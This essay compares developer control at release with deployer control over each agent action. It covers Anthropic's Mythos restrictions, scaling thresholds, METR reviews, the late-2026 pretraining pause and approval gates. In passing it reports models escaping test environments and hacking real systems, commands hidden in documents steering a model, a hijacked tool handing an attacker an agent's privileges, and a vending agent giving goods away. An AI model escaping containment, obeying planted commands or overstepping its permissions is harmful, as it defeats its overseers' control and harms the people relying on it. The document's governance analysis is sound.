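# Dividing Authority over AI Between Developers and Deployers

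## Developers, deployers and the two decisions to be made

AI governance is the laws, institutions and company practices that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. One open question is whether the company that trained a capable AI system or the organisation that deploys it should have final authority over it. The question now matters in practice because AI systems send messages, change records and make payments, whereas earlier systems mostly produced text for a person to read.

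Some writers propose splitting the authority. Developers, perhaps with government backing, would decide whether a dangerous capability becomes available. The organisations that use AI would decide whether each consequential action goes ahead. A consequential action is one with material effects, such as a payment, a disclosure or a change to a live system. In this debate, final authority means the right to make a decision that can't be appealed within the arrangement, though a court or regulator may still punish whoever made it.

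### How a model reaches use

A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains a model and decides on its release. A trained model on its own can answer questions, but it cannot open a bank's records or send an email. A system builder adds an interface and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and standing instructions. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, give Salesforce and SAP as examples of software vendors that build models into their products in this way. A deployer, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, then puts the system to work under its own authority. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use the term "recipients" for people who feel the system's effects but had no part in producing them. For a bank, these are mostly its clients.

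The names for these roles vary between writers, which causes confusion. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle and "user" for the bank. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) follows the European Union's AI Act, in which the bank is the "deployer" and the model's developer is the "provider".

Developers know the limits and failure modes that their own testing has found. They can retrain the model, add filters, restrict who gets access or withdraw it altogether. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended access to two of them after their launch in June 2026 and later restored it. A developer that releases an open-weight model, by publishing its trained parameters, gives up this power over every copy already downloaded. Developers also see some of what happens after release. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30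 days to detect attacks, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services. But developers do not normally know what a customer is using the model for, or why.

The system builder knows, and can change, which tools the model can use and when it must stop to ask for approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that use such systems, gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs a person's approval to edit one or run a command. Each organisation can tighten or loosen these defaults to suit a project.

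Deployers understand best how they will use the system and how a mistake would harm them. They choose the staff, the data and the permissions, and they can switch the system off. But they usually don't know about the risks introduced earlier in the supply chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons: suppliers keep some of that knowledge confidential, suppliers never had some of it, and some risks arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's, so nobody could have found them before the system went into use. The client at the end of the chain sees the result and can complain about it.

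Each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, a limit also described in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). The sequence from developer to client is a simplification. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations. They describe the result as a network, because a firm may supply one partner and buy from another. Many firms also hold several roles at once. OpenAI is a research lab, supplies models and deploys its own chatbot. A bank that builds its own agent on a purchased model is both system builder and deployer. If the bank also trains that model further on its own data, it somewhat resembles a developer. Hacker and colleagues think the point at which it becomes one could have "billion-dollar implications", since each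 role carries different duties.

### Release decisions and action decisions

The first decision is whether a capability should be available at all, and to whom. The second is whether a particular action should be taken in a specific situation.

Recent launches show how much it can matter who gets access to a model. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Capability gating is the general name for withholding,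 restricting or delaying a model or one of its abilities until tests and safeguards meet a set standard.

For an action decision, take the rule that four of the largest US banks adopted within one week in October. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that customers' outside AI agents may view accounts at these banks but may not move money on their own. The banks were not judging how dangerous any model was. They allowed one kind of act and refused another, whichever model lay behind it. (Strictly, the customer is the deployer in this case and the bank owns the system on which the agent wants to act, so a third party can hold a veto over actions as well.)

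A developer makes a release decision a few times a year. It binds every customer at once, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tests on the model. An action decision may come up thousands of times a day inside one organisation, and it depends on facts that no test of the model could contain. Getting one decision right does not settle the other. A model that is safe to sell can still send a document to the wrong address, and a bank's careful approval of every payment does not show whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power grid.

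In practice the two decisions overlap, because a release decision can also determine how single requests are handled. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it put separate AI systems in front of the model to screen requests. Requests that appear to concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities go to a weaker model instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But these filters sort by subject and signs of misuse, so they cannot tell a proper transfer of an ordinary business file from an improper one.

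### Why agents made the action decision pressing

When AI systems only answered questions, few people worried about who authorised actions, because a person carried them out. An employee would read the system's draft and press send. Reed and colleagues point out that such a person may end up rubber-stamping whatever the system suggests. Still, an identifiable person made the final decision, and the employer could train and discipline them.

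An agent removes this step unless somebody deliberately puts it back. Gardhouse and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that acts on its own in pursuit of a complex goal, with only light or occasional human oversight. A person supplies the goal, and the agent works out how to reach it over many steps, revising its plan as it learns more. It acts through tools, ranging from search engines to payment systems, so its capabilities depend heavily on which tools the system builder and the deployer have given it and on whether it may change records or only read them.

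Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment that shows the kind of trouble this brings. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office and told it to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. The agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It did much better there with improved models and better oversight tools, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the improved system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A rule about which dangerous capabilities may be sold would have allowed the agent, because the sums were trivial and the mistakes had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. The shop lacked someone with the right to refuse the giveaway.

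The usual way to restore that right is an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or a rule allows it. IMDA describes a range of arrangements. At one end, a person approves every action. In between, the agent stops only before significant steps, or only before critical ones such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the other end, the agent runs freely and people check its actions afterwards. Someone has to choose an arrangement for each kind of action, and the agent's capabilities alone do not settle the choice. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) writes that a bank must also consider the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

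### A client file and a law firm

Suppose a bank has hired an outside law firm to advise on a loan dispute. The bank uses an AI agent that it bought from a system builder, which built it on a developer's model. An employee asks the agent to get the client's file to the lawyers by the end of the day. The agent finds the file, chooses a file-sharing service, creates a link and proposes to send it. Zexun Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) uses a handoff like this as a test case. Wang observes that the seemingly mundane request becomes sensitive because the agent may decide by itself how to send the file, where to send it or which account to use.

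Some of the facts that bear on the decision sit with the developer:

- how the model did in specialised tests before release, including tests for dangerous abilities that an ordinary customer could not run;
- how steadily it keeps to its instructions late in a long task;
- which tricks are known to get it past its rules, such as commands hidden in a document that it reads;
- what kinds of attack have appeared in other customers' traffic.

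Others sit with the bank:

- whether the link opens for anyone who has it or only for named people at the law firm;
- whether the account on the file-sharing service belongs to the bank or to an employee personally;
- whether the bank has approved this law firm to receive client files;
- whether somebody with the authority to do so cleared this transfer for this dispute, or the bank merely tolerates such transfers in general;
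- how sensitive the file is, and what the bank's regulator and its contract with the client allow.

The division between the two lists is not strict. A bank with good engineers can test the model on its own documents and learn something about how it fails. A developer that retains traffic may hold the agent's request for a month, possibly with parts of the file in it, but that traffic may not show whether the law firm is an approved one. The system builder, whose knowledge is on neither list, knows best whether the approval gate holds the link back or only notifies a supervisor once the link is live. This matters here because IMDA counts sending communications among the irreversible actions that should need a person's approval. Even if the bank cancels the link, it cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

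Now suppose that the link goes to the wrong people. The bank can protest that nobody warned it how the model behaves in long tasks. The system builder can show that its tool met its specification. The developer never knew that the law firm existed. This is a responsibility gap, a harm that no party was both answerable for and able to prevent, or for which each party can blame another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a closely related "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread across several actors. Reed and colleagues report that the UK's financial regulator has a similar worry that it may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for the outcome when firms hand functions to autonomous AI.

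Developers and deployers also have conflicting commercial interests. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and universities. In this account, developers want to sell their models without significant liability for what deployers do with them, and deployers want to avoid liability for things beyond their control. The participants also asked whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw material or a maker of components. A raw material supplier is responsible for little beyond the material's general soundness, whereas people can trace a fault in a finished product back to a component maker. Because the law holds banks directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems, some already negotiate specific terms with developers.

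### Who should decide

Three positions on final authority have emerged. Supporters of control at release want the developer, or a government with authority over it, to make the decisive check before a capability spreads, since the developer is usually the first to see a danger. Supporters of control by the deployer start from the second list above and hold that an organisation which knows the local facts and bears the consequences should make the final decision on what an AI system does in its name. The third position, which Wang states explicitly, is to divide authority so that the developer, or an authority above it, decides whether a dangerous capability is released, the deployer decides whether a concrete action proceeds, and a case that raises both concerns needs both controls. On that view, the developer would have settled long before the loan dispute whether a model this capable could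 be sold to banks, but would have no say over the link, which the bank would decide on and answer for.

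## The case for control when a model is released

An approval gate protects people only if the organisation running it wants to protect them. A criminal group that rents a capable model is also a deployer, and it will approve every step of its own attack. To stop such a group, someone earlier in the supply chain must have withheld the dangerous ability or built a product that blocks its use.

Well-meaning deployers also have weak incentives to guard against the worst harms, because their own customers are rarely the victims. If a bank's AI agent makes a bad payment, the client will complain and the bank may have to refund the money. But a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may have no connection with the company whose account the attackers used, and a disease engineered with a model's help would spread to people who had never used the model.

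Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of control at this stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place" and on how they test those safeguards. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will withhold it at signs of trouble, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

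Developers also have the first chance to notice problems. A model may be used inside the company for months before any customer has it, and some models never go on sale. Over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) recounts. Because this happened during testing, deployers such as banks and hospitals could not have vetoed it.

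The last part of the argument is that release can be irreversible. This is plainly true of open-weight models, but only partly true of models that customers reach through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch those off. Even then, switching a model off does not retrieve a weapon recipe that somebody has already saved or repair a network that an attacker has already entered.

These arguments apply to a short list of extreme harms, and Amodei does not extend them much further. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries more that regulators will slow down applications of AI, such as new drugs, than that they will miss the risks in them. Someone could accept all of these arguments and still think that a bank should decide for itself which files its agent may send.

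### From the first test to withdrawal

Capability gating turns the argument into a procedure. Companies differ in the details, but the order of the steps is roughly the same.

The developer starts by evaluating the model for particular dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Testers often weaken or remove the model's refusals first, to learn what an attacker who got past those refusals would gain.

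The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold. Fixing the threshold in advance makes it harder to raise it later in order to release a valuable product. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The framework applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) uses the term "critical capability levels" and adds early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one.

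Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for the speed of progress, because a company whose AI rapidly builds better AI may advance faster than its safety work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

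When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards. Some prevent misuse, such as classifiers, which automatically screen requests and answers. Others protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. The framework also sets out how the company should reach its decision. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but final authority stays with the company's leaders.

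If the safeguards are good enough for some users but not for everyone, the developer can restrict access to organisations it has vetted. It releases the model generally when it thinks the safeguards will also hold against users it hasn't vetted. If it hosts the model, it can still withdraw it later. The procedure continues after release, because developers also attach usage policies to what they sell, and customers may add tools that give a model new abilities after testing.

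The early steps are under some strain because the tests are becoming less informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a 186-page document for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models score so close to the top that the tests can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but in the blogger's view it did so with noticeably less conviction than before. Without tests that separate models, developers have to estimate whether a model has crossed a threshold, and people can dispute their estimates.

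### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known use of restricted access began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

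Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and could have led to disruption in finance, infrastructure and national security. His company built the model, so the warning also advertises its product. Still, the worry fits the theory of gating well, because everyone who relied on the software was at risk and hardly any of them could have known what the model could do.

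General release came in stages. The company launched Fable 5 with filters in June, then suspended two models and later brought them back. By November it was selling one model as Fable 5.2 to everyone and as Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. It had used restriction, filtering and withdrawal within about eight months, and by the end access depended more on who the user was than on which model they wanted to use.

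The restriction gained time, and the value of that time depends on the danger. Software companies can use a few months to patch their products, so that a similar model does less damage in the wrong hands later. Biological weaknesses cannot be patched so quickly, and Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Holding back a model with dangerous biological abilities for three months might only delay the danger by the same amount.

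Competitors also limit the time available. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that holds back an ability therefore delays its arrival on the market but can't prevent it.

A formal threshold may not have produced the restriction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, found it odd that Anthropic's August risk report left cyber risks out of its core threat models. He understands that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own to be included, but thinks the company has to deal with the risk in practice. If cyber risk lay outside the core of the framework, Anthropic's managers probably relied on their own judgement in holding Mythos back. They seem to have judged well. But they chose which firms got a head start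 on defence, and a small company outside the programme had nobody to appeal to.

### Who should hold the gate

Amodei now thinks developers should not have sole control when a model is released. He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that serious risks were coming but not what form they would take, and that laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He argues that with Mythos the risks have arrived and disclosure is no longer enough.

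His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. An airline can't put an aircraft into service on the manufacturer's word, and on this view a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, should not go on sale that way either. The June proposal would work as follows:

- Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power must go through tests by a qualified third party.
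- The tests cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- A government agency can do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- If the results show an unacceptable risk, the government can "block or deter" the model's deployment. Amodei also wants it to be possible to reverse a release.
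- Developers must protect their model weights, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Amodei acknowledges that when Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Such problems are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy, which may be why the proposal specifies the four areas and leaves the content of the tests to the testers.

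President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 falls well short of this because the review it sets up is voluntary. The review may give officials an early look at a model and give the developer useful advice, but a developer that dislikes the advice can release the model anyway. The order therefore leaves final authority with the company. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental move towards a greater role for government and asked for more.

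By November, Amodei also wanted control before release. His second essay on pacing proposed letting the government block a frontier model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its sale. This follows from his premises. If a model could deceive the developer's staff or escape from the developer's servers before it is released, a check on the day of release comes too late. CyberScoop reports that he suggested Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to determine when a pause is warranted.

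### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Whether the state needs such a power depends partly on how well developers behave without it. Anthropic's record is mixed, and the evidence about it is unusually good because the company publishes regular risk reports and has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, check some of them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not accept that the report's argument was sufficient or that its evidence adequately supported this rating. The risk was not necessarily high, but a careful reader could not derive the rating from the evidence.

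In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

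A difference of 0.03 matters only because the company's policy uses two as a trigger. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the doubt at the one point on the scale where doubt mattered, and the omission suited the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

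On the same day METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

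Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read it alongside the policy and gave a personal opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

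Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

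That reason is respectable, but it creates a problem for public accountability. If publishing the evidence of acceleration helps rivals accelerate, then both safety and profit are reasons for secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which one motivated a particular redaction. One way around this is to show the evidence to someone with legal authority and a duty of confidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study at all and wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

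The terms of outside review have at least improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review. Anthropic did not do so, and it removed nothing. For the November study, Anthropic could remove information, but METR could tell readers about any removals and whether they mattered to the findings. METR had also received far more data. Even so, Anthropic could have refused to give any of this access.

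In its August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. It raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though only to "low". A developer with no interest in honesty would have kept quiet about the gap. But the gap also shows that a developer can justify a release with a safeguard that does not fully work for most of a year, without anyone outside the company being able to notice.

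### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced several acts of restraint, which some news coverage conflated. The first was a delay to pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if progress on security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) was too slow. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

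The second was a pause on the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also try a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

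The release pause is capability gating in its simplest form. Anthropic withheld the product because its safeguards fell short of the standard, and gave up sales as a result. This counts against the view that a developer will never hold back a product when money is at stake. But Anthropic used its own standard to decide on the pause, and can use the same standard to end it.

The training delay attracted more attention and more doubt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated its effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

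In the same model, the waiting period has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, the full automation of AI research would arrive about 2 weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions from a model of future events, so the ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the figures.

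Amodei said that the six-week pause was mainly for protecting the weights against theft and improving the model's alignment, so the delay of 2 or 3 days doesn't measure whether the pause worked. If Anthropic used the time well, the next model could be considerably safer even though it arrived almost on schedule. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether Anthropic did. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would invite a whistleblower.

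Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Taking that many people off other work is some evidence that the company is serious about safety.

### Conflict of interest and concentrated power

The obvious objection to letting a developer decide whether to release a model is that it makes its money by releasing models. Anthropic had become a listed company less than two weeks before the November announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

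Amodei replies that competition can also reward caution, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after he announced the delay, which seems to support his view, but this was a single day's price. Investors may have been rewarding prudence, or they may have concluded, much as Lifland did, that the company would lose very little time.

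Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the reply fails on its own terms. The lead that lets Anthropic raise other companies' safety practices also pulls those companies towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If Anthropic's own practices are still "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, getting everyone to copy them does little to make up for this. Amodei admits the tension between leading on safety and speeding up the field. In his November essay, he calls for a law that would place evaluators inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, so his case doesn't rest on corporate virtue. Anthropic has already let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

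A public authority with the power to block a release seems the right answer to the conflict of interest. Anthropic has shown that a developer can sometimes restrain itself, but its restraint doesn't bind its competitors, and its August report shows how a company may describe a borderline result when it judges its own results. A public authority would deal with both problems.

The power to block releases would also create a new danger, because whoever controls the release of the most capable models has a great deal of power over everybody else. A government could use this power to punish a company it dislikes, or to keep the best models for its own police and army. Amodei shares this fear to a surprising degree for someone proposing the power, and writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants checks on both. The blocking power would cover only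 the four risks, depend on third-party tests, and follow a defined administrative process to guard against favouritism and secret decisions.

The checks on the company side have done little so far. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold it to its mission. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

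On the government side, Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. An official who wanted to block a model for bad reasons could probably find a defensible reading of the tests. Lifland still supports the power to block models, arguing that it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which inspectors can measure. The group also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so purely national control of releases would not be enough.

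The agency's narrow scope is the most convincing of Amodei's protections. An agency that may consider only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and runaway research has little excuse to interfere with how a company uses a model it has lawfully bought. It could have stopped the sale of Mythos to the public, but it would have no authority to decide whether a bank's agent may send a client's file to a law firm.

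## The case for giving deployers the final say over each action

An authority that examines only catastrophic risks leaves nearly every ordinary decision about AI to others. Wang would leave decisions about releasing models upstream, but argues that these ordinary decisions belong to the deployer. In Wang's view, a developer's duty to make a safe product ("provider safety") does not give it a general right to decide what its customers' systems may do ("provider sovereignty"). A developer may understand a model better than anyone else and still have no good claim to decide whether a hospital's agent may disclose a particular record.

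### Four reasons to prefer the deployer

Deployers should have the final say, the argument goes, because they bear most of the consequences of mistakes. If a bank's agent sends a client's file to the wrong people, the bank has to answer to the client, the regulator and perhaps a court, while the developer might lose a customer. Wang describes the danger of letting the developer decide as "authority without consequence". A developer in that position could be too strict as well as too lax, since it also wouldn't bear the consequences if a refusal made the bank miss a court deadline.

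This reason is strongest when the harm falls on the deployer or on people who can hold the deployer to account, such as clients. It is much weaker for harms to strangers, which are the main argument for control at release.

The deployer also knows facts that the developer lacks. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a payment service. The developer sees only the command, while the deployer knows whether the service is live, what else depends on it, whether staff can undo the change, and whether company rules permit changes at that hour. Or an agent may be about to give a contractor temporary access to a restricted system during an emergency. Only the deployer knows who may grant the exception and when it should expire. Wang thinks such requests are dangerous because urgency and social pressure get people used to exceptions that are hard to reverse.

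Wang argues that a developer's uniform rules can set a minimum standard but cannot settle whether one bank's transfer satisfies that bank's own contracts and approval chain. This is a reply to the objection that deployers vary in competence, so uniform rules would be safer than thousands of local ones. If the bank sent the developer all the relevant facts, the developer would be applying the bank's rules on the bank's behalf, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain.

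Large organisations also buy from several suppliers at once. Anthropic and Microsoft both sell platforms that host agents, LangSmith records what agents do across different suppliers' products, and Nvidia sells software for adding rules to an AI application. If each supplier had final authority over the actions that passed through its product, a bank would have several inconsistent sets of rules, and would have to start again whenever it changed supplier. Wang concedes that this matters less where one supplier runs nearly everything, the actions are low-risk and nobody asks for records, but thinks such simplicity seldom lasts because organisations later add other suppliers and tools of their own.

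The remaining reason is that, after an incident, an auditor or regulator will ask what the agent proposed, who approved it and what then happened. A deployer can buy the software from someone else, but Wang argues that it usually cannot hand over the duty to explain. That duty is a good reason for the deployer to keep the records, but a weak one for it to make the decision, because a developer could decide and the deployer could still file the paperwork. As a case for giving deployers the final say, it depends on the point about consequences.

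Wang also says the thesis would be seriously weakened if organisations accepted lasting liability for their agents' actions and still preferred to leave final authority with developers.

### The six criteria

Wang turns these reasons into six criteria and scores each side on them.

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
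| Context sensitivity | Can it tell apart actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does control survive a mixture of suppliers' systems? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does a usable record of the decision remain? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it see dangers in the model early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid adding to the power of a few firms? | Weak | Strong |

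The deployer wins five to one, but the count means little. Wang gives a one-line reason for each pair of scores, but no rule for telling "moderate" from "strong" and no weights. Someone who cared most about bioweapons could accept every score and still prefer the developer.

The scores for context have the best support, because the examples of the file, the payment service and the emergency access all bear on them. If anything, "moderate" is too high for developers, who cannot see many of the deciding facts. The scores for consequences are also backed by argument, and they fit the fact that companies are ordinarily responsible for what they do to their clients.

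Wang argues for the developer's low scores on portability and evidence but offers little argument for the deployer's high ones. A bank with final authority has no portability if it runs every approval through one supplier's tool, and little evidence if it keeps poor records. A "strong" score describes a deployer that already uses a well-designed control system, so these two scores measure the system more than who should decide.

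Wang cites figures from Stanford University as evidence that power over AI is concentrated among developers. Industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, and the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 that year. These figures are a fair reason not to give developers more power than they need, but they don't establish that deployers should have "strong" authority, since some deployers are very large banks and government ministries.

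Wang rates deployers "moderate" at seeing dangers in the model but gives no support for the rating. "Weak" would be more consistent with the rest of the argument, since Wang accepts elsewhere that developers may see signs of dangerous ability that no downstream organisation could reliably observe in time.

The remaining argument is that deployers know more than developers about their own affairs and suffer more from mistakes in them. For ordinary business actions, that is probably enough to justify giving deployers the final say. Wang also admits to being closer to one control system than to its alternatives, and warns that this could bias the comparison.

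### How a deployer controls what an agent does

The right to refuse an action is of little use unless something can stop the agent. Deployers have several ways to stop it, most of which come from older computer security.

The simplest way to stop an agent from taking an action is to withhold the permissions it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. It gives the example of an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, gains all the agent's privileges, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. Nobody notices at first, because the actions appear in the logs as those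 of a trusted agent.

IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent rights they do not have themselves. It also prefers limits that software enforces over instructions in the agent's prompt. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an instruction such as "never email customer data without approval" makes a violation less likely, but does not prevent one if the agent ignores the instruction or an attacker persuades the agent to break it. Removing the agent's access to email does prevent it from sending the data that way.

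Permissions, however, cannot reflect what an agent did earlier. An agent that may read a database and send email could leak the database, although each step is allowed. Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose judging each step together with the steps before it. Their policy function takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the next step would break a rule. This addresses the underlying problem, but their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

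**Approval gates.** Between allowing everything and forbidding everything, a deployer can let rules sort the actions. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) defines an exact procedure:

1. If any rule that applies to the action says "deny", the system denies it.
2. Otherwise, the action goes to a person if an applicable rule says "review", if required evidence is missing, or if no rule applies.
3. The system allows whatever is left.

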